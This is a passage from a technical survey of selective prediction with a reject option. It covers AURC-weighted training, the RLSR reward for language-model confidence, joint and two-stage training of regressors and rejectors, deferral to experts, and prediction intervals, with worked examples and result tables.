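In 2023, Feng and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of the rejection rule. They trained networks with SelectiveNet and with methods that use an extra "reject" output, including Deep Gamblers. Then, without retraining, they ignored the selection head or the extra output and ranked cases by the highest class probability. This consistently lowered selective risk across their datasets and coverages, with no extra computation. They concluded that the earlier methods worked because they trained a classifier that generalised better, and that the best selection rule comes from the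 classifier itself. They also added the entropy of the class probabilities to the training loss, which pushes the network towards confident predictions, and this lowered the risk further. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* later included, as a separate method, the combination of SelectiveNet's loss, the entropy term and selection by the highest class probability.

The selection head probably does worse than the class probabilities for two reasons. First, its training loss ranks cases differently from the probability of error. Second, it has few errors to learn from, as does a two-stage rejector fitted to the predictor's own training cases.

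Joint training could still be beneficial despite this finding. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the features in two dimensions for networks trained at a coverage of 0.70. The rejected images formed fairly clear clusters by class in the ordinary network but were mixed together in SelectiveNet. They suggest that SelectiveNet saves capacity by not separating images it will reject. If so, the selection head improves the predictor during training by deciding which cases count, and it can be dropped afterwards.

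### Weighting cases by confidence

If the selection head mainly weights the training cases, the predictor's own confidence could weight them instead. Training to minimize the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) does this, so it needs no separate rejector. It also needs no coverage target, because AURC averages the selective risk over all coverages.

AURC weights each case's loss by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with confidence no higher than its own. This weight is the integral of 1/t over the coverages t at which the model accepts the case, from 1 − G to 1. The weights average 1, so AURC is a weighted average loss in which confident cases count more. The most confident tenth of cases has 33% of the total weight, and the less confident half has only 15%.

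Training works on small batches, where G is unknown. Zhou and colleagues propose two estimates of the weight. For a batch of n cases, let r be the rank of a case, counted from the least confident:

- w = 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − r + 1)
- w′ = −ln(1 − r/(n + 1))

The weight w gives exactly the usual sample value of AURC, while w′ is always slightly smaller. In a batch of 128, the median case gets about 0.69 from either formula, and the most confident case gets 5.43 from w and 4.86 from w′. The weight is least certain for the most confident case, where the typical error of w is about 1.3, compared with 0.09 for the median case. A larger batch doesn't reduce the error for the most confident case. Computing the weights takes little more than sorting the batch.

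Franc and colleagues had earlier used a simpler loss, SELE, which weights each case by r/n and never exceeds the sample AURC. They used it in two-stage training to learn a confidence score for an already trained predictor, whereas Zhou and colleagues train the predictor itself.

### What fine-tuning changed

For training, Zhou and colleagues replace the 0–1 loss with cross-entropy and keep the weights. Ranks change only in jumps, so they provide no gradient, and the network improves its ranking only through the weighted cross-entropy. They took trained image networks and continued training for 30 passes through the data, in batches of 128. The table gives AURC on the test images, multiplied by 100:

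| Network and dataset | Cross-entropy | SELE | AURC weights w |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 4.97 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 7.92 | 7.01 | 7.06 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.14 | 3.87 | 3.86 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 6.65 | 6.58 | 6.53 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 6.23 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 10.79 | 10.59 | 10.56 |

The AURC weights lowered AURC by 7% to 11% on these CIFAR-10 networks and by 2% to 4% on the CIFAR-100 networks. The second formula, w′, gave almost the same results. SELE did about as well, although Zhou and colleagues show that it estimates AURC poorly. SELE's largest weight is only twice its average, so the very large AURC weights at the top don't seem necessary for training.

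The CIFAR-10 values, 4 to 8, are surprisingly high. The selective risks that Geifman and El-Yaniv reported in 2019 imply an AURC of about 1 on the same scale for their ordinary network. Either the networks here were weak or these values measure cross-entropy instead of errors. The comparison also gives no accuracies, so the gain could come from a better ranking, a better predictor or both.

### Focal and inverse focal loss

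Two older losses also reweight cross-entropy. Focal loss multiplies it by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class, and so emphasises cases the network finds hard. Inverse focal loss multiplies it by (1 + p)^γ and emphasises easy ones. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, describe the AURC weights as similar to those of inverse focal loss. But AURC weights depend on how the network's confidence ranks among other cases, whether or not its answer is right. The difference is large for confident mistakes, as these examples with γ = 2 show:

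| Case | p | G | Focal | Inverse focal | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 3.80 | 2.30 |
| Hesitant and right | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.11 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.30 |

The columns use different scales, so weights can be compared only within a column. Of the three cases, inverse focal loss gives the confident mistake the lowest weight, while focal loss gives it the highest. AURC gives a confident mistake the same high weight as a confident right answer, so AURC resembles inverse focal loss only on cases the network gets right.

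This may explain why the two behaved differently in the paper's calibration tests, which measure how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Across ten combinations of network and dataset, inverse focal loss always gave a larger calibration error than plain cross-entropy, while AURC weights gave a smaller one in eight. The paper's own loss stops increasing the weight once confidence passes a certain level, because the order among very confident cases is mostly noise. It gave a lower calibration error than full AURC weights in nine combinations and an equal one in the tenth.

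AURC training also lowered accuracy at full coverage on CIFAR-10, by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points for all four networks. ResNet50, for example, fell from 94.5% to 93.3%. A predictor trained with little weight on hard cases can be expected to do worse on them. The paper doesn't report selective risk, so its results don't show at which coverages AURC training is worth the loss in accuracy.

### Training a language model to rank its answers

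Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, apply the AURC weights to language models. The model generates an answer followed by a numerical confidence, and the user accepts answers whose confidence is above a threshold. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 32 answers to each question, a checker marks them, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that question.

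The proposed method, RLSR, is compared with two existing ones. RLVR rewards only correct answers. RLCR also penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence s and the outcome.

| Method | Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 1 | 0 |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − s)² | −s² |
| RLSR | w | −w |

Here w is the first of the two batch weights. Luo and colleagues pool 1,536 answers to 48 questions and rank them by stated confidence. The most confident answer gains 7.9 if right and loses 7.9 if wrong. The median answer gains or loses 0.69, and the least confident almost nothing. AURC only penalises errors, so under it a right answer would earn the same whatever its confidence. Luo and colleagues therefore give right answers a positive reward that rises with confidence. This doesn't change the optimum, because the weights always add up to the same total.

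RLSR also provides a training signal when all 32 answers to a question are right or all are wrong. RLVR gives the answers equal rewards in both cases, so the model learns nothing from them. RLSR favours the more confident answers when they are right and the less confident ones when they are wrong.

For a single answer, though, the reward is cruder than AURC. An answer that is right with probability q has an expected reward of (2q − 1)·w. If the other answers in the pool stay the same, the best confidence is the highest possible when q is above one half and the lowest possible when q is below. Training therefore pushes up the confidence of both an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 90% chance, but four times as hard for the second. Under RLCR, by contrast, the best stated confidence is q.

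Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, either on HotPotQA, where a question requires combining several facts, or on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems. They tested each version on similar questions and on other tasks, including general knowledge, science and common sense. Selective risk is in percent:

| Training | HotPotQA: AURC | HotPotQA: risk at coverage 0.1 | HotPotQA: risk at coverage 0.5 | Other tasks: AURC | BigMath group: AURC | Other tasks: AURC |
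|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 54.0 | 62.2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 54.5 | 58.2 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 46.5 | 49.6 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 34.0 | 42.8 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The first four columns of results are for models trained on HotPotQA, and the last two are for models trained on BigMath. RLSR had the lowest AURC in all four settings and also did best on a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its advantage over RLCR was large on HotPotQA but only 0.02 after training on BigMath.

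RLSR's gains seem to come from a better ranking, unlike the gains Feng and colleagues examined. At full coverage, its error rate was typically about the same as RLVR's and RLCR's or slightly higher, and its advantage appeared as coverage fell. Luo and colleagues also compared the models' confidence on HotPotQA questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. RLVR's average confidence was 1.00 on the right answers and 0.98 on the wrong ones, so it was almost no help in ranking them. RLCR's averages were 0.45 and 0.39, and RLSR's were 0.89 and 0.52.

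RLVR's stated confidence is a weak baseline for this reason, but a user could use a different confidence score, such as one based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Luo and colleagues tried several such scores, and RLSR had the lowest AURC or tied for the lowest with each one, so the result is harder to attribute to a poor choice of score.

A model can be well calibrated and still select poorly. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotPotQA, RLSR selected better than RLCR, even though its calibration error was 0.24 and RLCR's was 0.05. Rescaling the confidences after training doesn't improve selection if it leaves their order unchanged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that such rescaling has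 little effect on the gap between a classifier's ranking and a perfect one.

### A risk target on medical questions

Luo and colleagues also tested the HotPotQA models on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, with a limit of 25% on selective risk. All three trained models got 57% to 59% right at full coverage. For each model, they chose a threshold on 1,272 questions and applied it to another 1,273. RLVR couldn't meet the limit at any threshold. RLCR met the limit on the first set, but its selective risk was 27.8% on the second, at a coverage of 1.4%. RLSR had a selective risk of 21.1% on both, at a coverage of 3.0%.

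These percentages come from very few answers. On the second set, RLCR got 13 of its 18 accepted answers right, and RLSR got 30 of 38. If one more of the 18 had been right, RLCR would have met the 25% limit. With 8 errors in 38 answers, the 95% binomial upper bound on RLSR's selective risk is about 35%, so the test doesn't certify that RLSR meets the limit either.

Coverage at a strict risk limit is low partly because training optimises the whole risk–coverage curve. Luo and colleagues suggest that when the user knows the risk limit in advance, training could maximise coverage at that limit instead. The method needs answers that a program can check, which excludes open-ended writing. It also needs a large pool of questions to rank. With 16 questions per pool instead of 48, AURC on HotPotQA barely changed, but on the other tasks it rose from 0.41 to 0.48, which is worse than the model's 0.44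 before any of this training.

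## Regression: training the regressor and the rejector with one loss

When the target is a number, such as a person's age, the predictor h also outputs a number and is often called a regressor. The rejection loss has the same form, and the prediction loss is usually the squared error (h(x) − y)².

### The variance rule

Under squared error, the conditional risk of h at x has two parts:

ρ(x) = (h(x) − E[Y | X = x])² + Var(Y | X = x)

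The first part, the squared bias, measures how far the prediction is from the conditional mean, which is the average answer at x. It is zero if h predicts that mean. The second part, the conditional variance, measures the spread of the answers at x, and no choice of h can reduce it. The best pair therefore predicts the conditional mean and rejects x when the conditional variance exceeds c. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* for a cost that may vary with x, extending a 2020 result by Zaoui, Denis and Hebiri.

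Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, the noise in y has variance x², and c = 0.25. The best model accepts every x below 0.5, so coverage is 0.5. The mean squared error is 0.083 on the accepted cases, compared with 0.333 over all cases. The rejection loss is 0.5 × 0.083 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.167.

These figures do not depend on the conditional mean. In classification, the class probabilities determine both the best answer and its risk, so a good estimate of them also provides the rejector. In regression, the conditional mean gives no information about the conditional variance. If the model predicts a weight of 70 kg, the typical error could be 1 kg or 20 kg. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, point out that two common designs from classification therefore fail, because the size of h(x) does not measure confidence and there are no class scores to which a "reject"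 score could be added. A regression model needs a second function, either an estimate of the conditional risk or a rejector r. The open question is whether to train it together with h.

The cost c is now in squared units of the target. For ages in years, c = 100 means that a rejection is as bad as an error of 10 years. In months, the same preference requires c = 14,400. The cost also has no general upper limit like the limit of one half for two classes. With the best predictor, c affects which cases the model rejects only when it lies between the lowest and highest conditional variance, which are 0 and 1 in the example.

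### A surrogate with two weights

The variance is unknown in practice, so Cheng and colleagues train h and r together on a surrogate loss. They treat the choice between accepting and rejecting as a binary classification problem:

(h(x) − y)²·Φ(−r(x)) + c·Φ(r(x))

Here Φ is a loss for binary classification, such as the hinge Φ(u) = max(0, 1 − u) or the logistic loss Φ(u) = ln(1 + e^(−u)). As r(x) rises, the squared error gets more weight and the rejection cost gets less. With the logistic loss, the best value is r(x) = ln(c/ρ(x)), which is positive exactly when the conditional risk is below c. In the example, this value is 1.39 at x = 0.25, zero at x = 0.5 and −1.39 at x = 1.

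The surrogate has the same form as the multi-class product loss, but squared error avoids the problem that ruled out cross-entropy there. Squared error is both the target loss and easy to minimise, and its lowest expected value at x is the conditional variance, which the rejector has to compare with c.

Cheng and colleagues prove two consistency results. First, if Φ is always positive, as the logistic loss is, every case keeps some weight, so the conditional mean is the best predictor for any fixed rejector. The hinge loss gives a case no weight once r(x) is −1 or lower, so h can take any value there, and the guarantee covers only correctly accepted cases. Second, if Φ is also consistent for binary classification, the best r has the right sign everywhere.

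They also bound the excess rejection loss in terms of the excess surrogate loss u. With the hinge loss, the bound is u. They state the same bound for the sigmoid loss, but in the version they used in experiments, where the two weights add up to 1, it should be 2u. For example, if the conditional risk is 2, c = 1 and r(x) is just above zero, the loss from accepting is 1 higher than from rejecting, but the surrogate is only 0.5 above its minimum.

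For the logistic loss, the theorem gives the bound as the smaller of 2u and 2√((M + C)u), where M is an upper bound on the conditional risk of h and C on the cost. The proof supports only the larger of the two. With M + C = 1.25 and u = 0.0001, the larger is 0.022 and the smaller is 0.0002, so the printed bound is about a hundred times smaller than the one the proof supports.

All these results concern pairs (h, r) at or near the minimum of the surrogate. But the surrogate multiplies a function of h by a function of r and isn't jointly convex in h and r, so training may not reach such a pair.

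### Slow-Start

At the start of training, h's squared error is usually far above c, so the rejector soon learns to reject everything. The surrogate then gives the squared error little or no weight, and h stops improving. For example, suppose an untrained network predicts an age of 0 for a person of 50, and c is 100. The squared error is 2,500, and the best r(x) under the logistic loss is ln(100/2,500) = −3.2, which gives the squared error a weight of only 0.04. Under the hinge loss, r(x) falls to −1 and the weight is exactly zero.

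Cheng and colleagues avoid this with what they call Slow-Start, which trains h alone at first and adds the rejector later. They trained h alone for the first 40 of 100 passes through the data on a set of face photographs, 50 of 300 on tissue images and 200 of 1,000 on small tabular datasets. Their method therefore begins as two-stage training, with h fitted to all cases, and then becomes joint training.

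### Results on images

BreastPathQ contains 2,579 images of breast tissue, each with a pathologist's score between 0 and 1 for the share of tumour cells. AgeDB contains about 16,400 face photographs with ages from 0 to 101. Cheng and colleagues trained h and r with shared layers from a standard image network, ResNet-50, and used mean absolute error as the binary loss. They compared this model with an ordinary network that answers every case. The third column of the table gives a stricter baseline, which is the better of using that ordinary network and rejecting every case at a loss of c. The BreastPathQ costs and errors are multiplied by 1,000.

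| Dataset | c | Answer all or reject all | Joint training | Rejected | Squared error on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastPathQ | 5 | 5.00 | 4.37 | 73% | 2.70 |
| BreastPathQ | 10 | 10.00 | 8.22 | 60% | 5.50 |
| BreastPathQ | 15 | 15.00 | 11.11 | 53% | 6.84 |
| BreastPathQ | 20 | 16.77 | 13.84 | 41% | 9.53 |
| BreastPathQ | 25 | 16.77 | 16.01 | 24% | 12.91 |
| AgeDB | 60 | 60.00 | 59.80 | 95% | 54.25 |
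| AgeDB | 80 | 80.00 | 77.10 | 76% | 67.32 |
| AgeDB | 100 | 100.00 | 92.94 | 58% | 82.89 |
| AgeDB | 120 | 100.34 | 96.80 | 37% | 82.44 |

On BreastPathQ the method clearly identified the harder images, and at c = 15 it lowered the loss by 26% compared with the better simple option. On AgeDB the reduction was never more than about 7%, and at c = 120 it was smaller than the variation between runs. The choice of binary loss affected the results on AgeDB too. With the hinge loss at c = 120, the model rejected 67% of the photographs and had a loss of 111.5, which was higher than that of the ordinary network that made a prediction for every photograph.

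Cheng and colleagues also counted false rejections. On BreastPathQ at c = 10, the model rejected 43% of the images on which its squared error was below c. Even the best possible rejector would make many false rejections, so this rate is less bad than it looks. For example, if the noise is normal with variance 2c, the best rejector correctly rejects because the expected squared error is 2c, yet 52% of the actual squared errors are below c.

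### Comparison at similar rejection rates

Cheng and colleagues compared the joint method with SelectiveNet and with a plug-in method, which estimates the mean and the variance separately and rejects the cases with the highest estimated variance. All three used small networks on four tabular datasets. The other two methods received the joint method's rejection rate as their target, so the squared error on accepted cases is roughly comparable. These are the results at the second-lowest and highest cost for each dataset:

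| Dataset | c | Rejected, joint | Joint | Plug-in | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4 | 34% | 2.30 | 2.36 | 2.40 |
| Abalone | 6 | 19% | 2.93 | 2.94 | 2.92 |
| Auto-mpg | 6 | 37% | 3.83 | 5.64 | 6.29 |
| Auto-mpg | 13 | 13% | 7.42 | 6.68 | 7.79 |
| Housing | 12 | 45% | 7.40 | 9.76 | 8.20 |
| Housing | 20 | 9% | 9.59 | 11.16 | 8.79 |
| Concrete | 30 | 44% | 19.29 | 25.13 | 21.48 |
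| Concrete | 60 | 13% | 30.33 | 31.23 | 30.51 |

The joint method had the lowest error in 14 of the 17 settings. The plug-in method had the lowest error on Auto-mpg at c = 13, and SelectiveNet did on Housing at c = 20 and, by 0.01, on Abalone at c = 6. All three settings use the highest cost for their dataset, where the joint method rejected the fewest cases. This fits the capacity argument, since a predictor gains little from ignoring rejected cases if there are few of them. But the datasets are small, and many of the differences are within the spread across the ten repetitions. On Housing at the lowest cost, for example, the joint method accepted only about 16 of the 101 test cases.

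On Concrete, SelectiveNet rejected more cases than its target (20% instead of 12% in the last row) and still had a slightly higher error, which counts in favour of the joint method. But the choice of binary loss could matter as much as the choice of method. On Housing at c = 16, the rejection loss was 10.12 with mean absolute error and 8.52 with a squared binary loss.

The type of predictor mattered more than either. On Concrete, a linear predictor trained jointly with a linear rejector at c = 60 rejected 56% of cases and had a rejection loss of 52.0. The small network had a mean squared error of 34.4 without rejecting anything.

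### Low noise, high bias, never learned

Li and colleagues object that minimising the rejection loss over h and r together can stop at a bad solution, even when h and r may be any functions. The rejector depends only on the squared bias plus the variance. If that sum is high because of the bias, the right response is to improve h, but the rejector can remove those cases from training before h improves on them.

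In the example with noise variance x², suppose h is wrong by 1 for every x below 0.5 and correct elsewhere. The conditional risk is then at least 0.25 everywhere, so the best the model can do is reject every case, at a loss of 0.25 instead of 0.167. Changing h by less than 0.5 doesn't help, because the remaining bias keeps the squared error above c. The pair is therefore a local optimum. Li and colleagues construct such a pair for any continuous distribution whose conditional variance is below c in some places and above it in others.

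Alternating between h and r can get stuck in even more places. Suppose h is wrong by 1 only for x below 0.2, where the noise is lowest. The best rejector for this h rejects those cases, and the best h for this rejector can take any value on them, so neither step changes anything. The rejection loss stays at 0.214, and h stays wrong on the easiest fifth of the cases.

These constructions let h change at one input without changing at others. In a network or a linear model, predictions at different inputs share parameters, so training on accepted cases may also correct h on rejected ones. Starting from an ordinary least-squares fit, as Slow-Start does, makes a large bias in a low-noise region less likely. The proof also concerns the rejection loss itself. The hinge surrogate has the same trap, but the logistic surrogate always gives rejected cases some weight, so h can still improve on them,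 though slowly.

Li and colleagues observed a collapse when they tested differentiable triage, an earlier method that updates h mainly on cases where h's squared error was below c in the previous round. The method rejected every test case on all eight datasets at all four costs. On a dataset of wine ratings at c = 2, its loss was 2.00, compared with about 0.24 for most of the other methods.

They also ran SelectiveNet for regression without its auxiliary head, a test that Geifman and El-Yaniv had not published. The version with the head had the lower error in 16 of the 24 combinations of dataset and rejection budget. Most differences were small, but on the Concrete dataset with a 30% budget, the error was 45.2 with the head and 66.0 without it.

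### What the consistency theorems leave out

Li and colleagues also argue that the two consistency theorems of Cheng and colleagues are wrong as stated. The theorems let h and r come from chosen function classes but don't require those classes to contain the Bayes-optimal predictor and rejector. The missing condition on h is called weak realizability.

A small example shows why joint training is needed. Suppose h can only output one constant, y is always 0 for 60% of cases and always 10 for the other 40%, and rejecting a case incurs a loss of c = 1. No constant equals the conditional mean in both groups, so the best h depends on which cases the rejector accepts. The least-squares constant is 4, which gives squared errors of 16 and 36. Both exceed c, so the rejector has to reject every case, for an average loss of 1. With h = 0, it can accept the first group without error and reject the second,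 for an average loss of 0.4.

When weak realizability does hold, the theorem is correct, but the main reason for joint training then disappears.

The constant predictor shows another difference from classification. When x determines the class and the rejector is unrestricted, the most accurate predictor is always the best one for rejection too. In this example, joint training lowers the loss from 1 to 0.4 even though x determines y, because the least-squares constant lies between the two groups and is too far from both.

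The regression surrogate also has an advantage over the classification surrogates when the choice of predictors is limited. With the hinge and an unrestricted rejector, its lowest value for a given h is twice the lowest rejection loss that h can achieve. Minimizing it over both h and the rejector therefore gives the best pair, even if h can only be a constant. In the earlier example with four inputs, minimizing the two-class and multi-class surrogates gave a worse pair.

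The difficulty is finding that minimum. In the constant example, Slow-Start leads to h = 4. If the rejector then moves to −1 for both groups before h has moved far enough, both weights are zero and training stops with a loss of 1. Slow-Start prevents one kind of collapse, but it also starts the joint phase at the two-stage solution, where a limited predictor can get stuck.

### Deferral to one or several experts

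Mao and colleagues generalise the surrogate to deferral. For one expert, they replace c with a cost c(x, y) that depends on the expert's error, and they allow any bounded loss in place of squared error. The method of Cheng and colleagues is the special case with squared error and a cost that doesn't depend on y.

With several experts, the deferral function chooses between the predictor and each expert, like a classifier with one class per option. In the surrogate, each option's weight is the sum of the other options' losses. If the predictor has a loss of 4 and two experts have losses of 1 and 9, the weights are 10 for the predictor, 13 for the first expert and 5 for the second. The option with the lowest loss gets the largest weight, so training favours it most. The predictor's loss appears in every expert's weight, so the surrogate subtracts the extra copies.

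Mao and colleagues prove a consistency bound that also covers limited function classes. It has the same kind of gap terms as their multi-class bounds, so it is also uninformative when the predictor is too limited. The bound can also be loose. With the logistic loss, it grows with the square root of the product of the excess surrogate loss and the largest possible loss. For ages between 0 and 101, the largest squared error is over 10,000, so an excess surrogate loss of 1 allows an excess rejection loss of more than 100.

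They compared joint and two-stage training on three tabular datasets with one, two or three experts, each with and without a base cost for deferring. Joint training had the lower mean squared error in 14 of the 18 comparisons, though most differences were within the variation between the three runs. The largest gains were on Concrete with one expert. With no base cost, the error there was 104.4 after joint training and 114.7 after two-stage training, compared with 120.2 for the predictor alone. Cheng and colleagues reported errors of 111 for a linear model on this dataset and 34 for a small network. The predictor in the deferral test was therefore probably weak, and joint training can reduce the error most when the predictor is weak.

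### Adding an interval

A user may want to know how large the error could be on the cases the model accepts. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) train one network, SelPI, that predicts a value, outputs an interval, and decides whether to answer. The interval always contains the predicted value and should contain the true value for 95% of cases.

The obvious rejector for such a model rejects a case when its interval is wider than a threshold. If the intervals were accurate, this would resemble the variance rule, since noisier cases need wider intervals. But on most datasets, wide learned intervals missed the true value less often than narrow ones. A width threshold therefore tends to reject intervals that contain the true value and keep some that are too narrow to contain it.

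SelPI instead has two selection heads and answers only if both accept. One learns to reject cases where the interval is likely to miss the true value, and the other learns to reject cases where the predicted value is likely to be far off. If each head accepts 85% of cases, together they reject at most 30%, so they accept at least 70%. Training penalizes a joint acceptance rate below this minimum. As in SelectiveNet, auxiliary outputs fit all cases during training, and the designer trains a new model for each coverage target.

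Rubi and Katz compared the learned heads with a width threshold on the same trained model, so only the rejector differed. At a coverage of about 0.7, the median miss rate on 18 tabular datasets was 5.4% for the learned heads and 11.3% for the threshold. On a score that combines width with a penalty for misses, the learned heads did better on all 18 and on two image datasets. The advantage was small where the noise was nearly the same for all inputs, which leaves the variance rule little basis for separating inputs.

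SelPI had mixed results against SelectiveNet, which predicts only a value. At a coverage of 0.7, SelPI had a lower root mean squared error on 14 tabular datasets, tied on two and lost on two. The median improvement was 3.8%, but on one of the two losses, a dataset about ship propulsion, its error was 84% higher. SelectiveNet also did better on IMDB-WIKI, a large set of face photographs, with a mean absolute error of 6.3 years against 7.6. Rubi and Katz tuned SelPI for each dataset but ran SelectiveNet with its published settings and a different network, so the tabular comparison probably favours SelPI.

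Two of their other tests bear more directly on joint training. In the first, SelPI answered every case, and its error was typically 4.4% higher than that of the interval model it is based on. The additional outputs alone raised the error by 0.6%, so most of the increase came from training for the cases the model would accept. In the other test, they trained the interval model, froze its shared layers and then trained a selection head on them. This two-stage version was worse on 15 of the 18 tabular datasets, by 5.6% at the median and by up to 54%. However, the frozen layers had learned features for predicting intervals, and a rejector with its own features might have done better.

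Delaying part of the objective helped Cheng and colleagues, who called this Slow-Start, but a similar delay did not help SelPI. When Rubi and Katz added the penalty for missed values only later in training, the upper and lower bounds could cross and stay crossed, so they apply all penalties from the start. The trained model's intervals have no finite-sample guarantee on the accepted cases. Standard conformal calibration could provide one for all cases together, but not for the accepted cases alone, because selection breaks the exchangeability it relies on.

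## Regression: fitting the regressor first and the rejector afterwards

In two-stage training, h learns from every case before the rejector can remove any. Estimating how large h's error will be at each x is then a second learning problem.

### The plug-in method

The variance rule requires the conditional mean and the conditional variance. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, replace both with estimates, for a user who sets a rejection rate ε instead of a cost. Their plug-in method has three steps:

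1. Fit h to the labelled data with any regression method.
2. Compute the squared residual (y − h(x))² of each labelled case, and fit a second regression that predicts it from x. The output v(x) estimates the conditional variance.
3. Compute v(x) for N unlabelled cases, and set the threshold so that a share ε of them lie above it.

With nearest neighbours, h(x) is the average answer of the k labelled cases closest to x, and v(x) is the average squared residual of the same k cases. Inputs with the same neighbours get the same v(x), so the method adds a tiny random number to each value to break ties.

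Denis and colleagues give an exact formula for the excess rejection loss. Let m(x) be the conditional mean and t the optimal threshold, which also serves as the rejection cost:

excess loss = E[(h(X) − m(X))² · 1{accepted}] + E[|Var(Y | X) − t| · 1{wrong decision}]

A decision is wrong if the optimal rule would have decided the other way. Wrong decisions near the threshold t add little to the expected loss. If t is 0.25, accepting an input with a variance of 0.27 adds only 0.02.

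The excess loss tends to zero as the data grow if the estimates of the mean and the variance are both consistent, the true variance is bounded, and neither the true nor the estimated variance takes any single value in a noticeable share of cases. Even if the variance estimates are poor, the rejection rate differs from its target on average by at most a constant times 1/√N, where N is the number of unlabelled cases. With a target of 50% and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the difference is typically about 1.6 percentage points.

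For nearest neighbours, Denis and colleagues also prove how fast the excess loss shrinks. With n labelled cases and d input variables, it is at most a constant times

n^(−2/(d+2)) + (log n)^(α+1) · n^(−(α+1)/(d+2)) + N^(−1/2)

The three terms come from estimating the mean, the variance and the threshold. The result assumes that the mean and variance change smoothly with x, that the inputs fill a bounded region without sparse areas, and that y is bounded or has normal noise. The exponent α describes how few cases have a variance near the threshold. The share of cases whose variance is within s of the threshold must be at most a constant times s^α. In the earlier example with noise variance x² and a threshold of 0.25, this share is about 2s, so α is 1.

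At α = 1, the variance term shrinks as fast as the mean term, apart from the logarithm, so the rejector hardly slows learning. Learning may still be slow, because with eight input variables, halving the mean term takes 32 times as much labelled data. If many cases lie near the threshold and α is 0, halving the variance term takes about 1,000 times as much.

In tests on two small datasets, the rejection rates were close to their targets. On Airfoil, a set of noise measurements from aircraft wings, rejecting half of the cases halved the squared error of random forests. The choice of regressor mattered even more. On the same dataset, nearest neighbours had a squared error of 22.4 after rejecting half of the cases, while a support vector machine had 8.3 after rejecting only a fifth. On the other dataset, on the toxicity of chemicals to fish, the support vector machine's error did not fall steadily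 as it rejected more cases. Denis and colleagues suspected that a poor variance estimate was the cause. When they kept the same regressor but estimated the variance with a random forest, the error did fall. Two-stage training makes this fix easy because the designer can replace the rejector without changing h.

### Regions with few data

The theory rules out sparse areas, but real data have them, and there the variance estimate may be far too low. Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, therefore accept x only if a statistical test shows that the variance is below c. If the estimate averages over M training cases near x, all weighted equally, their condition is

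v(x) ≤ c · (1 − z·√(2/M))

where z depends on the significance level β. At β = 0.05, z is 1.645. With 100 nearby cases the estimate must be below 0.77c, and with 10 it must be below 0.26c. With five or fewer, the model rejects whatever the estimate is. At β = 0.5, z is zero and the rule is the plug-in rule.

The test therefore rejects both noisy inputs and unfamiliar ones. Noskov and colleagues prove that the excess loss at inputs with a variance above c falls exponentially fast, provided the average covers a narrow enough region, but the test also rejects more inputs that it should accept. Noskov and colleagues assume that accepting a bad prediction is worse than rejecting a good one. The rejection loss makes no such distinction, so a user who has already included the harm of errors in c would count that harm twice.

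### Splitting the excess loss

The plug-in theory relies on estimates that converge to the true mean. Li and colleagues analyse two-stage training for any regressor, including one that never gets there. They start from the truncated loss:

T(h) = E[min(ρ(X), c)]

At each x, the best rejector for h incurs the smaller of the conditional risk ρ(x) and the cost c. T(h) is therefore the rejection loss of h with its best rejector, and it does not depend on r. Minimising T directly is still difficult because it is flat wherever ρ(x) exceeds c.

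Ordinary squared loss can take its place. The conditional risk is the variance v plus the squared bias b², and capping both at c can only shrink the difference between them:

min(v + b², c) − min(v, c) ≤ b²

The average of b² is the excess squared loss of h, so the excess truncated loss is never larger than the excess squared loss. Suppose h is off by 0.3 everywhere in the example with noise variance x² and c = 0.25. Its excess squared loss is 0.09, but its excess truncated loss is 0.041, because the bias adds no loss on cases that the model would reject anyway.

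Both excesses are measured relative to the best unrestricted function, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that least squares finds the best regressor in a limited class. In the earlier example with a constant predictor, the constant 4 has a lower squared loss than the constant 0 (24 against 40) but a higher truncated loss (1 against 0.4), so joint training still has an advantage.

The rejector also has to estimate ρ(x). If ρ̂(x) is the estimate and the model accepts x when ρ̂(x) is at most c, then

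excess rejection loss ≤ E[(h(X) − m(X))²] + E[|ρ̂(X) − ρ(X)|]

The two terms are the prediction error and the error in estimating the conditional risk. The second term arises because the choice to predict or reject can only be wrong if ρ̂(x) and ρ(x) lie on opposite sides of c. A wrong choice adds |ρ(x) − c| to the expected loss, which is then at most |ρ(x) − ρ̂(x)|.

The bound separates the designer's two tasks, but it can be very loose. Suppose c is 2 and an input has a true risk of 50 and an estimated risk of 30. Rejecting it is correct, but it still adds 20 to the second term. On data where squared errors are typically far above c, the bound may exceed the loss from rejecting everything.

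### Why the rejector needs held-out errors

Li and colleagues estimate ρ(x) from validation cases that h hasn't seen. For each such case i they compute the squared error ℓᵢ, and then average these errors with weights that fall with distance from x:

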